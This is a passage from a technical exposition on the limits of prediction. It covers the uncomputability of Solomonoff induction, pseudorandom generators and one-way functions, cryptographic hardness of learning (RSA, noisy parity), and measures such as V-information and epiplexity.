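| Input 110 writes 01 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| Input 11101 writes 01 | 13/32 | 1/4 | 0.62 |
| Input 111010 writes 010 | 13/32 | 17/64 | 0.65 |

Here the last estimate is exact because the toy machine has only four commands. On a universal machine the discoveries never end, and the estimate can keep rising and falling.

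A variant of Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can approximate the ideal predictor's probabilities from below. Suppose one could. Whenever the predictor's probability of a 1 was above 1/2, the method would eventually confirm it. We could then build a sequence by searching for a run of 1s after which the method confirms that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2, writing a 0 after that run, and repeating this forever. Each search would succeed because continuing with only 1s would give a computable sequence, on which the predictor's probability of another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of these 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

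This proof is Sterkenburg's. The original proof, in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), was longer and used the result described earlier about sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it.

### Levels of computability

The ideal predictor's probabilities are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nothing signals that they have settled. Leike and Hutter place the versions of the universal prior on a scale logicians use to grade uncomputable problems.

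| Level | What an ordinary program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy requested | Laplace's rule |
| Lower semicomputable | Guesses that only rise towards the value | M(x) |
| Limit-computable | Guesses that settle on the value but may rise and fall first | The ideal predictor's next-bit probabilities |
| Beyond limit-computable | No guesses that are sure to settle on the value | The universal prior without the programs that stop writing |

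The levels differ in how a program can check a claim about a value. If M(x) is greater than 1/4, the running total eventually passes 1/4, which proves the claim. If it isn't, the total never passes 1/4, but the program can't tell at any stage that it never will. The estimate of a prediction can pass 1/4 and later fall back, whether or not the true value is greater than 1/4, so passing 1/4 doesn't prove the claim.

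The two ways of dealing with the missing probability differ in how hard they are to compute. The rescaled prior that Solomonoff preferred is limit-computable, and so are its predictions. Removing the programs that eventually stop writing is harder, because identifying them means answering a question about their entire future. Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal machines the resulting prior is not limit-computable. To approximate it, an agent would need an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

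Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise ordinary computers cannot approximate it. Solomonoff induction meets this requirement, but limit-computability only guarantees an accurate answer eventually, and an agent needs one in time to act.

### Acting before the approximation settles

Suppose the history has 1,000 bits, and the programs that have reproduced it so far have a total weight of 2^(−40). A 20-bit program has written the first 600 bits correctly and is still running. If it writes the other 400 correctly, it will have about a million times the weight of all the others combined, and its next bit will dominate the prediction. If it never does, it contributes nothing. An agent with a deadline can't always find out which will happen. A general method for doing so would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining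 whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Putnam's construction also rules out a more modest guarantee, in which a computable rule calculates, for each history, how long to run the approximation to get within 0.01 of the ideal probability. With such a rule the agent's estimates would be computable, and the construction could use them to choose each bit. The ideal predictor's probability for each bit that occurs would then never exceed 0.51, yet it should tend to one because the sequence is computable. The same argument works for any margin of error below 1/2, though an estimate may still happen to be very accurate on a particular history.

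Sterkenburg points out that an agent approximating M must decide when to stop and predict. If a computable rule makes that decision, the agent is itself a computable predictor and fails on some computable sequence. Otherwise, the agent is not following a method that a computer could carry out, and being able to approximate M does not help it.

### Neth's dilemma

When critics object that the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders usually point to the long-run agreement described earlier. They usually answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by saying that agents can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies do not work together.

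Any approximation that an agent can use is a computable probability measure, so it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then doesn't guarantee that their probabilities merge. Neth cites a stronger result that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart published in 2018. If one measure gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence moves the two towards the greatest possible disagreement.

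For example, suppose one agent uses only Laplace's rule, while another gives half its weight to the rule and half to "alternate". Both agents are computable. After ten alternating bits, the second agent is about 99.96 percent sure that the alternation will continue forever. The first agent always gives this probability zero, because Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to any single infinite sequence. With more alternating bits, the difference between the two agents' probabilities approaches one.

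A defender could accept only approximations that agree on which events are impossible. But by Putnam's theorem, each approximation excludes some computable sequence, so all the others would have to exclude it too. That would require an assumption about the world beyond its being computable, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. The defender must therefore give up either universal convergence or usable guidance, because the usable approximations may disagree forever and no agent can calculate with the universal priors, which do converge.

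One reply is that an agent's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that it uses the approximation only to report them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since everything it does comes from a computable process. This doubt seems justified, because the agent's behaviour would fit any other uncomputable prior with the same approximation equally well.

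The dilemma has a limited scope, though, because the two agents can disagree indefinitely only if at least one of them has left the true source out of its mixture. If both mixtures include it, both agents converge on the true probabilities and therefore on each other. The argument undermines the claim that the choice of machine never matters in the long run, but it does not show that sensible approximations will usually disagree.

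### An uncomputable standard for computable methods

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies norms that limited reasoners cannot satisfy but might approach. An uncomputable standard can still rank computable methods. For instance, a method that limits how many steps each program may run approaches the universal prior as the limit rises, so in this sense higher limits are better. A later section describes such methods.

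Sterkenburg doubts that the ranking gives much guidance. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine that, within some finite limits, runs only that method, so every computable method counts as an approximation to some universal predictor. Fixing a machine first would avoid this, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another. It also gives no way to tell which approximations do better in the short term, and none has the universal convergence that made the ideal attractive. In Sterkenburg's view, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Arguments for a particular approximation look like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

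A simple calculation supports these doubts. Suppose we rank two methods by how much their log loss on a known history exceeds the ideal predictor's. The ideal predictor's loss is subtracted from both, so it cancels, and we can get the same ranking by comparing the two methods' losses directly, without the ideal. Ranking the methods by their expected performance on future data could make use of the universal prior, but the order would then depend on which universal machine defines the prior.

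Although no computable agent can carry out the ideal inference, the mathematics behind it is still useful. An equal mixture of 1,000 computable predictors loses at most about 10 bits more than the best of them on any sequence, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. This guarantee follows from dominance in a finite mixture, and agents can have it today. A later section discusses whether an ideal that nobody can reach places any obligation on a limited reasoner.

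### Why strong predictors must be complex

An agent could accept that it will miss some computable sequences and aim to learn all the simple ones. Legg and colleagues examined what this requires, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure the complexity of both sequences and predictors. Their predictors guess one bit at a time, and a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

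A simple predictor can learn a single sequence even if the sequence is very complex. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a tiny program that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes on the random bits and none after them.

Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much more demanding. By Putnam's construction, a predictor whose shortest program has k bits guesses every bit wrongly on some sequence of complexity at most k + c, where c is the length of the extra instructions. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this failing sequence must have a complexity greater than n. So k + c is greater than n, and

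k > n − c

For example, a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a program of about a million bits. The ideal predictor can learn every computable sequence despite having a short definition only because it is not computable.

Some predictors nearly reach this limit. One stores the number of programs of up to n bits that write forever. To predict the next bit, it runs every program of up to n bits until that many have written enough output to cover the history and the next bit. It then uses the next bit from the first of these that agrees with the history. Once the history is long enough, only programs that write forever can produce this much output, and those that disagree with the history are ruled out one by one. The stored number takes about n bits, and n takes a few more. But no general procedure can find this number, because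 finding it would again require solving the halting problem.

Legg and colleagues prove a related limit on mathematics. In any consistent formal system, there is a complexity beyond which no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and run the predictor it described, so that predictor would have a short program after all. They estimate that the limit is of the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. They conclude that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

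These theorems concern guarantees that cover every sequence up to some complexity. A short program may still do well on the sequences an agent is likely to meet, and someone could build a powerful predictor without being able to prove that it is powerful.

### Uncomputable, infeasible and feasible prediction

Putnam's theorem concerns what a computer can and cannot do in principle, but many computable methods would also take too long to run. For example, a predictor that runs every program of up to 300 bits for a million steps each and mixes the results is computable, since the number of steps is finite. But there are about 4 × 10^90 such programs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

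Better hardware raises this practical limit only slowly. A machine that tested 10^18 programs a second for a year could cover all programs of up to 83 bits. A machine a thousand times faster would add about ten bits to that length. Neither machine would make the ideal predictor's exact probabilities computable.

Laplace's rule, by contrast, needs only a count and a division for each prediction, and a laptop can easily mix a thousand such predictors. These methods also fail on some sequences, which take just as little computation to produce. Legg and colleagues note that their results still hold if the measure of complexity includes running time or memory, because reversing a predicted bit takes almost no computation. If a predictor takes a millisecond for each bit, an opponent with a copy can generate, at about the same speed, the sequence that defeats it.

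## Differences that an unbounded predictor detects and an efficient one cannot

Putnam's construction produces a sequence that one given computable predictor fails to predict, though another may predict it easily. Cryptographers try to design programs whose output no efficient predictor can predict. If these programs work as intended, a history can contain overwhelming evidence about its source that no agent with realistic computing power can use.

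Suppose an agent receives a million bits, either from fair coin tosses or from a generator. The generator is a fast, deterministic program that expands a random 128-bit string, the seed, into a million bits. The agent has the generator's code but not the seed.

### Two measures of difference

A test A reads the million bits and outputs 1 for "generator" or 0 for "coin". Its advantage is

|Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(r) = 1]|

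where G(s) is the generator's output on a random seed s, and r is a string of a million coin tosses. A test that ignores its input has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

Statistical distance puts no limit on the test. For two distributions X and Y it is

Δ(X, Y) = ½ Σ |Pr[X = z] − Pr[Y = z]|, over all strings z

which equals the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. In the example, the best test checks whether some seed produces the string. It always outputs 1 on the generator's output. At most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings have a seed, so on coin tosses it outputs 1 with probability at most 2^(−999,872). The statistical distance is therefore almost exactly 1, the maximum.

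Computational indistinguishability uses the same advantage but considers only efficient tests. *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness* (Goldreich, 2001) defines it for two families of distributions, each with one distribution for every size n. A test is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. The families are indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. The definition can't require an advantage of zero, because a test that tries a single seed has an advantage of about 2^(−128).

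A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program whose output is longer than its seed and computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. By Kolmogorov's measure, a million bits of such output are far from random, since a program of a few thousand bits, containing the generator's code and the seed, can print them all. Goldreich concludes that randomness depends on the observer, and illustrates this with a coin spinning in the air. The coin's motion already determines how it will land, but a person who has to call it still has an even chance. Instruments that record the motion don't help if the person can't process the recording in time, but a fast computer connected to the instruments might help.

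The two measures can differ without any unproven assumption. Goldreich shows that, for large n, some distribution covers at most 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings of length n, yet no circuit with 2^(n/8) logic gates can tell it from coin tosses with an advantage of 2^(−n/8) or more. The proof picks the strings at random and counts circuits to show that almost every choice works. But sampling from this distribution may be infeasible. If two sources can be sampled efficiently and are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable, then pseudorandom generators exist.

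### The evidence in the seed example

The coin hypothesis gives every string of a million bits a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). Under the generator hypothesis, the program runs on a random seed, so a string that exactly one seed produces has a probability of 2^(−128). If the generator is the source, the full history provides 999,872 bits of evidence for it over the coin.

Suppose the generator starts with 2^(−2,000) times the coin's weight. The first 128 or so bits provide almost no evidence, because about as many seeds fit any short history as would fit by chance. After that, usually only the true seed remains, and each further bit adds one bit of evidence for the generator.

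| Bits observed | Evidence for the generator | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 2^2,000 to 1 for the coin |
| 1,128 | 1,000 bits | 2^1,000 to 1 for the coin |
| 2,128 | 2,000 bits | Even |
| 3,128 | 3,000 bits | 2^1,000 to 1 for the generator |
| 1,000,000 | 999,872 bits | 2^997,872 to 1 for the generator |

The ideal predictor's log loss is about one bit per observation until near bit 2,128, and almost zero afterwards. If the source is the coin instead, the tosses soon rule out the generator hypothesis. After t tosses, an average of 2^(128−t) seeds still fit by chance, so by toss 168 the probability that any seed fits is below one in a trillion.

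An agent could imitate this by trying every seed and comparing the output with the history. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. At 10^18 trials a second, the full search would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. A one-year search would find the seed with a probability of about 10^(−13).

### Why failing to distinguish means failing to predict

A test examines a whole string, whereas a predictor guesses one bit at a time. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in the early 1980s that either can be used to define pseudorandomness. A generator's output is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient predictor, given the bits so far, can guess the next one with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Yao found the proof after his paper on the subject had appeared and never published it.

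One direction is simple. If a predictor guesses some bit of the generator's output correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, a test can run the predictor on a string and output 1 when the guess is right. On coin tosses the guess is right with probability 1/2, so the test has an advantage of ε.

The other direction uses a hybrid argument, which *Lecture 3* (Kalai, 2025) sets out in full. Suppose a test has an advantage of ε on n-bit strings and outputs 1 more often on the generator's output.

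1. Define mixed strings H₀, H₁, …, H_n. The first i bits of H_i come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses, so H₀ is all coin tosses and H_n is all generator output.
2. The probability that the test outputs 1 rises by ε in total between H₀ and H_n. There are n steps, so at some step, from H_(i−1) to H_i, it rises by at least ε/n.
3. These two strings differ only in how bit i arises, from a coin toss or from the generator.
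4. To predict bit i, take the i − 1 generator bits already seen, toss a coin for bit i, and fill the remaining places with coin tosses. Run the test on the result. If it outputs 1, guess that bit i matches the coin toss. Otherwise guess the opposite.

This guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n. For n = 1,000,000 bits and an advantage ε of 0.1, that is 50.00001 percent. If ε is non-negligible, ε/n is too, because n grows only polynomially with the length of the seed.

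If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor can do essentially no better than assign each next bit probability 1/2. It loses about a million bits on a history where the ideal predictor loses about 2,128. (The next section treats this unpredictable part of the data as time-bounded entropy.) This guarantee holds on average over seeds. For any particular seed, some fast program contains that seed and predicts every bit, but the agent's difficulty is finding that program.

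Collecting more output does not help either. Goldreich uses a similar hybrid argument for an agent that receives m samples, either all from coin tosses or all from the generator with a new seed each time. If a test had an advantage of ε on the m samples together, a slightly slower test would have an advantage of ε/m on one sample. A thousand outputs can therefore multiply a negligible advantage by at most about a thousand. By contrast, an agent can eventually detect the bias of the coin that lands 1 with probability 0.51 by counting the 1s over enough tosses.

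The same reasoning applies to programs that use random bits but aren't designed to test them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that makes random choices. If the program ran noticeably longer with the generator's bits than with coin tosses, timing it would be an efficient test, so this can't happen with a secure generator.

### Building a generator from a one-way function

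A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on a conventional computer.

Inverting f may be hard even if some bits of x are easy to read from f(x), so the construction needs a bit that stays hidden. Goldreich and Levin found one that works for every one-way function. It uses a random string r as long as x. The hidden bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, r selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so the hidden bit is 1. Anyone who could guess this bit from f(x) and r noticeably better than half the time could also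 invert f.

The simplest case is a one-way function f that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The generator takes x and r as its seed and outputs f(x), r and the hidden bit, so its output is one bit longer than its seed. Since f rearranges the n-bit strings, f(x) and r are exactly as random as coin tosses. Together they determine the hidden bit, but no efficient algorithm can predict it from them, so by Yao's equivalence the whole output is pseudorandom.

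A generator that adds one bit to its seed is enough to build a generator with output of any polynomial length. Each round runs the small generator, keeps the last bit as output, and uses the rest as the next seed, so a million rounds produce a million bits. Another hybrid argument turns a test with advantage ε against the long output into one with an advantage of about ε/1,000,000 against the small generator.

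Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Building a generator from a one-way function is much more complicated when the function is not one-to-one. The converse has a short proof. Take a generator that doubles the length of its n-bit seed. The function from seeds to outputs must be one-way, because an efficient algorithm that inverted it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. A test would run the algorithm on a string and check whether the seed it returned produces that string. This would usually succeed on the generator's output and almost never on coin tosses, because at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings have a seed.

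### What nobody has proved

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply that P ≠ NP, which is also unproven. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Checking a seed is easy, since it only requires running the generator and comparing the output. If P equalled NP, finding a seed would be easy too, and every generator would fail.

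Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. It would show that some problems have hard instances, but a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical outputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) notes that researchers don't yet know whether problems that are hard in the worst case stay hard on typical inputs, or whether such hardness would support secure cryptography. If one-way functions do not exist, a kind of efficient universal prediction becomes possible, as a later section explains.

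The definitions above concern what happens as the seed grows, so a family of generators could satisfy them and still be easy to break at 128 bits. To conclude that the million bits in the 128-bit example are useless to a real agent, one must also assume that no attack on this generator is much faster than trying the seeds. Cryptographers support such assumptions by looking for attacks and failing to find them.

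At a fixed length, the factor n in Yao's argument also matters. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* states the theorem with explicit bounds on time and advantage. If no predictor running within a given time can predict any bit of a million-bit output with probability greater than 1/2 + 2^(−40), the hybrid argument limits the advantage of a comparably fast test to about one in a million.

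### Rules that are hard to learn from enough data

A pseudorandom generator's designer intends its output to look random, but Kearns and Valiant (1994) showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a similar gap between unbounded and efficient predictors can appear when a learner sees labelled examples of a simple rule.

The main example uses RSA, a widely used encryption system. The owner of a key multiplies two large primes to get N, publishes N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. Anyone can encrypt a number x by dividing x^e by N and taking the remainder. The owner recovers x by raising the result to the power d and again taking the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and the exponents can be e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The owner recovers 4 as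 the remainder when 31⁷ is divided by 33.

The learner receives pairs of an encrypted number and one bit, which records whether the original number was odd. In the small example, 31 has the label 0 because the message was 4, and 26 has the label 1 because the message was 5. A short rule generates the labels by decrypting with d and reporting the last bit. An efficient learner that predicted the labels even slightly better than chance could be used to decrypt RSA messages, since an earlier theorem shows that guessing the last bit with a noticeable advantage is as hard as recovering the whole message. An attacker could create the training examples without the key's owner by encrypting random numbers with N and e, which are public.

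Kearns and Valiant call this learning problem "fair" because a small circuit computes the labels. One example is enough for a learner with unlimited computing power, because each example includes N and e, N has only one factorisation, and the factors and e determine d. No reasonable number of examples is known to help an efficient learner.

Kearns and Valiant extended the result to very simple rules by including in each example the remainders of the encrypted number's successive squares. These are easy to compute, so including them doesn't make the encryption easier to break, but they allow a small logical formula to decrypt the number. An efficient algorithm for learning logical formulae, finite automata or simple neural networks of fixed depth would therefore break RSA.

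Kearns and Valiant's theorem covers every form of hypothesis that is quick to evaluate, so the learner cannot avoid the result by switching to another such form. For some other classes, changing the form does make learning feasible. For example, finding a formula of a certain restricted kind that fits the data can be infeasible, while finding an equally accurate formula of a more general kind is easy.

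The theorem shows only that some rules in each class are hard to learn on specially chosen inputs, and most rules that an agent meets might be much easier. The conclusion also applies only to conventional computers, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor N efficiently. Kearns and Valiant note that a known algorithm learns finite automata efficiently if the learner may pick inputs and ask for their labels, so an agent that can experiment has an advantage over one that only observes.

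### Noisy parity

Learning parity with noise is an even simpler problem. The source has a secret string of n bits. For each sample, it picks a random n-bit string, adds up the secret bits at the positions where the random string has a 1, and labels the random string 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It then flips the label with a fixed probability, say 1/4.

If n is 500 and the agent has 5,000 samples, the true secret agrees with about 3,750 labels and a given wrong candidate with about 2,500. The probability that a given wrong candidate agrees with 3,600 or more is below 2^(−690). There are 2^500 candidates, so the probability that at least one wrong candidate does this well is below 2^(−190), and the data almost certainly determine the secret. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) uses the same argument to show that the number of samples needed is at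 most proportional to n at any fixed noise rate.

Without noise, finding the secret is a routine exercise in solving linear equations. Noise ruins this method because solving equations means adding them together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of s labels with noise rate η is correct with probability

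½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

With a noise rate of 1/4, the sum of two labels is right 62.5 percent of the time, and the sum of ten is right about 50.05 percent of the time. Solving 500 equations typically means adding about 250 of them together, which leaves no usable signal. The agent could instead keep picking sets of 500 samples until it finds one without errors, but this would take about 10^62 attempts on average.

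Blum and colleagues found a way to add far fewer equations. Their algorithm divides the n positions into blocks and sorts the samples by their last block. Adding two samples that agree on that block cancels it. The algorithm repeats this block by block until only the first is left. It then looks for a sum in which a single position remains, so that the combined label is a noisy copy of one secret bit. A majority vote over many such copies gives the bit. With five blocks of 100 bits, each copy combines only 16 samples. The method needs an enormous amount of data, because samples that agree on 100 bits are very rare. In its original form, it would need more than 10^40 samples for this problem.

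Vadim Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of samples needed by adding original samples together to make new ones, but his algorithm takes more time. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, September 2026) states that these two algorithms were still the best known after more than 20 years. In the table, O(·) hides a constant factor, the noise rate is fixed, and γ is any small positive constant.

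| Method | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every secret | O(n) | About 2^n |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | 2^(O(n/log n)) | 2^(O(n/log n)) |
| Lyubashevsky | n^(1+γ) | 2^(O(n/log log n)) |

If the agent knows that the secret has only k ones, trying every possibility takes about n^k steps. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) gives a method that matches the best known time at high noise, roughly (n/k)^(0.79k), and needs only slightly more than k samples. This is a large saving, but *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm makes the exponent grow more slowly than k.

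The evidence that noisy parity is hard is mixed. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites a proof that methods which use only averages over the samples need exponential time. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues is not limited to averages, and it runs faster than that bound. Kothari and colleagues found a similar gap for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general technique for optimisation. On a closely related problem, the hierarchy fails at a level that researchers usually take to mean exponential time, yet the new algorithm is faster. Lower bounds for one type of method have therefore been a poor guide to what other methods can do. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) adds that the known links to worst-case problems are too weak to rule out algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial time. The strongest argument for hardness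 is still that researchers have long tried and failed to find a fast algorithm.

Learning parity with noise is provably hard for agents with limited memory. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* shows that, at a fixed noise rate, any learner that receives samples one at a time needs either at least on the order of n² bits of memory or exponentially many samples to learn a parity function on n bits. The proof doesn't assume that P ≠ NP or that one-way functions exist, and the result holds however fast the learner can compute.

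An agent that could choose the strings could avoid this problem by asking about each position repeatedly and taking the majority answer, provided that each answer had fresh noise. About a hundred questions per position would recover a 500-bit secret with near certainty.

### What a hint adds

Suppose somebody gives the agent the 128-bit seed. The agent runs the generator and finds that the output matches all million bits of the history. Within moments, it has evidence that it could not have found in 10^13 years of searching, even though it has made no new observation of the source. The seed adds practically nothing for the ideal predictor, because the history and the generator's code already determine it.

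The agent doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the hint, even though this person may have chosen the seed after looking at the history. There are only 2^128 seeds, so the probability that any of them matches a million coin tosses is at most 2^(−999,872). The 999,872 bits of evidence already include a deduction of 128 bits for the choice of seed.

A partial hint can be enough to find the seed. Each correct bit halves the number of possible seeds, so 88 bits leave about 10^12. A computer that tests a million a second would get through them in about 13 days.

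Encryption depends on this difference between agents with and without a hint. Kalai describes a scheme in which two people share a seed. The sender runs the generator on the seed and flips each bit of the message where the output has a 1, and the receiver does the same to recover the message. An eavesdropper who lacks the seed sees a string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. In Kearns and Valiant's problem, the hint is the secret exponent d, which makes decryption easy and is also the short hypothesis the learner is looking for. In noisy parity, the hint is the secret string, which the agent can check by counting how many of the 5,000 labels agree with it.

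A hint such as the seed can show that a history fits the generator, but if the bits came from coin tosses, the agent would have to rule out all 2^128 seeds or find a shorter argument that none of them fits. For noisy parity, the corresponding problem is to certify that no secret agrees with noticeably more than half of the labels. Kothari and colleagues give the first algorithm that does this in less than exponential time, but with the number of samples that Lyubashevsky's method uses, it still takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps.

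## How much of the information in data a bounded observer can learn

In the seed example, a million bits contain overwhelming evidence about their source, yet an efficient agent without the seed can predict them no better than it could predict coin tosses. The two standard measures of information don't reflect this difference because they leave out the computation needed to find and run a predictor.

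Shannon entropy is the lowest expected log loss any predictor can achieve on a source. For the generator's output it is 128 bits, because only the seed is uncertain. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is also small, at a few thousand bits. Neither figure measures how well an efficient agent can predict the output, because such an agent can't weigh 2^128 seeds or find the right one.

Neither measure separates patterns from noise. A million fair coin tosses contain about a million bits by both measures, but an observer can learn nothing from them that helps predict the next toss.

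### Information that computation makes usable

The mutual information between X and Y is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows X. The data processing inequality states that no function t can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so t(X) cannot tell an observer with unlimited computing power anything more about Y.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spy who intercepts a message encrypted with RSA and wants to know whether it orders an attack. The public key is known, so with unlimited computing power the spy could compute the encrypted message from the decrypted one and vice versa. Both versions therefore have the same mutual information with the order. In practice, the spy can read the order only from the decrypted message.

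To measure this difference, Xu and colleagues specify a set V of predictors that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss that a predictor in V can achieve on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The predictive V-information is the fall in loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The set V must allow predictors to ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information equals the variance that a linear regression explains.

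A two-bit cipher shows how processing can increase V-information. Let Y be 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat", each with probability 1/2, and let the key be another fair coin toss. The encrypted bit is 0 if Y and the key match and 1 if they differ. X consists of the encrypted bit and the key, and each predictor in V can read only one of them. Either bit alone is a fair coin toss whatever Y is, so the best loss stays at one bit and the V-information is zero. Decryption replaces the encrypted bit with Y, which raises the V-information to one bit, while the mutual information remains one bit throughout.

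Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as making existing information more usable. The second description fits the cipher better because the two original bits already determine the order.

V-information also depends on direction. If V contains all efficient predictors and f is a one-way function, f(X) is easy to predict from X, but X is hard to predict from f(X). Xu and colleagues conclude that the V-information is much greater in the easy direction. One-wayness alone guarantees less, because f(X) may still reveal most of the bits of X. Finzi and colleagues prove a smaller gap for one-way functions that map the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. If an efficient model gave the correct input an average probability of q, sampling from the model would invert f with probability q, so q must be negligible. The model's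 expected loss is at least log₂(1/q), which is at least 40 bits if q is at most 2^(−40). As n grows, this bound eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

An observer can estimate V-information from samples if V is simple enough, and the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Choosing V is harder. Suppose V contains every fast program and all the spy's messages use the same RSA key. One program in V has the secret exponent built in, so the encrypted messages have as much V-information as the decrypted ones, even though the spy has no way to find this program. Finzi and colleagues similarly object that V-information limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it.

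### Separating structure from noise

V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer must learn to do so. An older measure, sophistication, measures how much an observer with unlimited time must learn. It uses two-part descriptions of a string, each made up of a program that halts on every input and an input from which the program prints the string. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program in any such description whose total length is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of coin tosses has low sophistication because the program only has to copy its input.

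Sophistication is hard to use. Finzi and colleagues note that high-sophistication strings exist, but that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds some limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. Adding only a time limit makes the measure useless. A short program can treat its input as another program, run it until the time limit, and print 0 if it hasn't finished. This program halts on every input, and it can print any string when given the shortest program that produces that string within the time limit. The first part of the description is therefore always short, even for highly structured strings.

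Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids this problem by describing a distribution instead of a single string. Let X be the data, treated as a random variable. The candidates are programs that can calculate the probability of any possible value of X, and draw samples, within a time limit T. Let P* be the candidate that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). The first measures the structure in the data for an observer with that time limit, and the second measures what remains unpredictable.

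For the seed example, suppose the two best candidates are those in the table, with stipulated lengths.

| Program | Length | Expected log loss | Total | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits | Very little |
| Average over all seeds | 3,000 bits | 128 bits | 3,128 bits | 2^128 runs of the generator |

Without a time limit, the second program gives the shorter total description, so the data have 3,000 bits of structure and 128 bits of randomness. Under a realistic limit, an observer can run only the first program, and the same data have 100 bits of structure and a million bits of randomness.

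### Why pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity

The table assumes that no other fast program does better. Finzi and colleagues prove that this holds for every secure generator. If the output has n bits and no efficient test has an advantage above ε, then for any polynomial time limit

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. For a million bits and an advantage of 2^(−40), nε is about a millionth of a bit.

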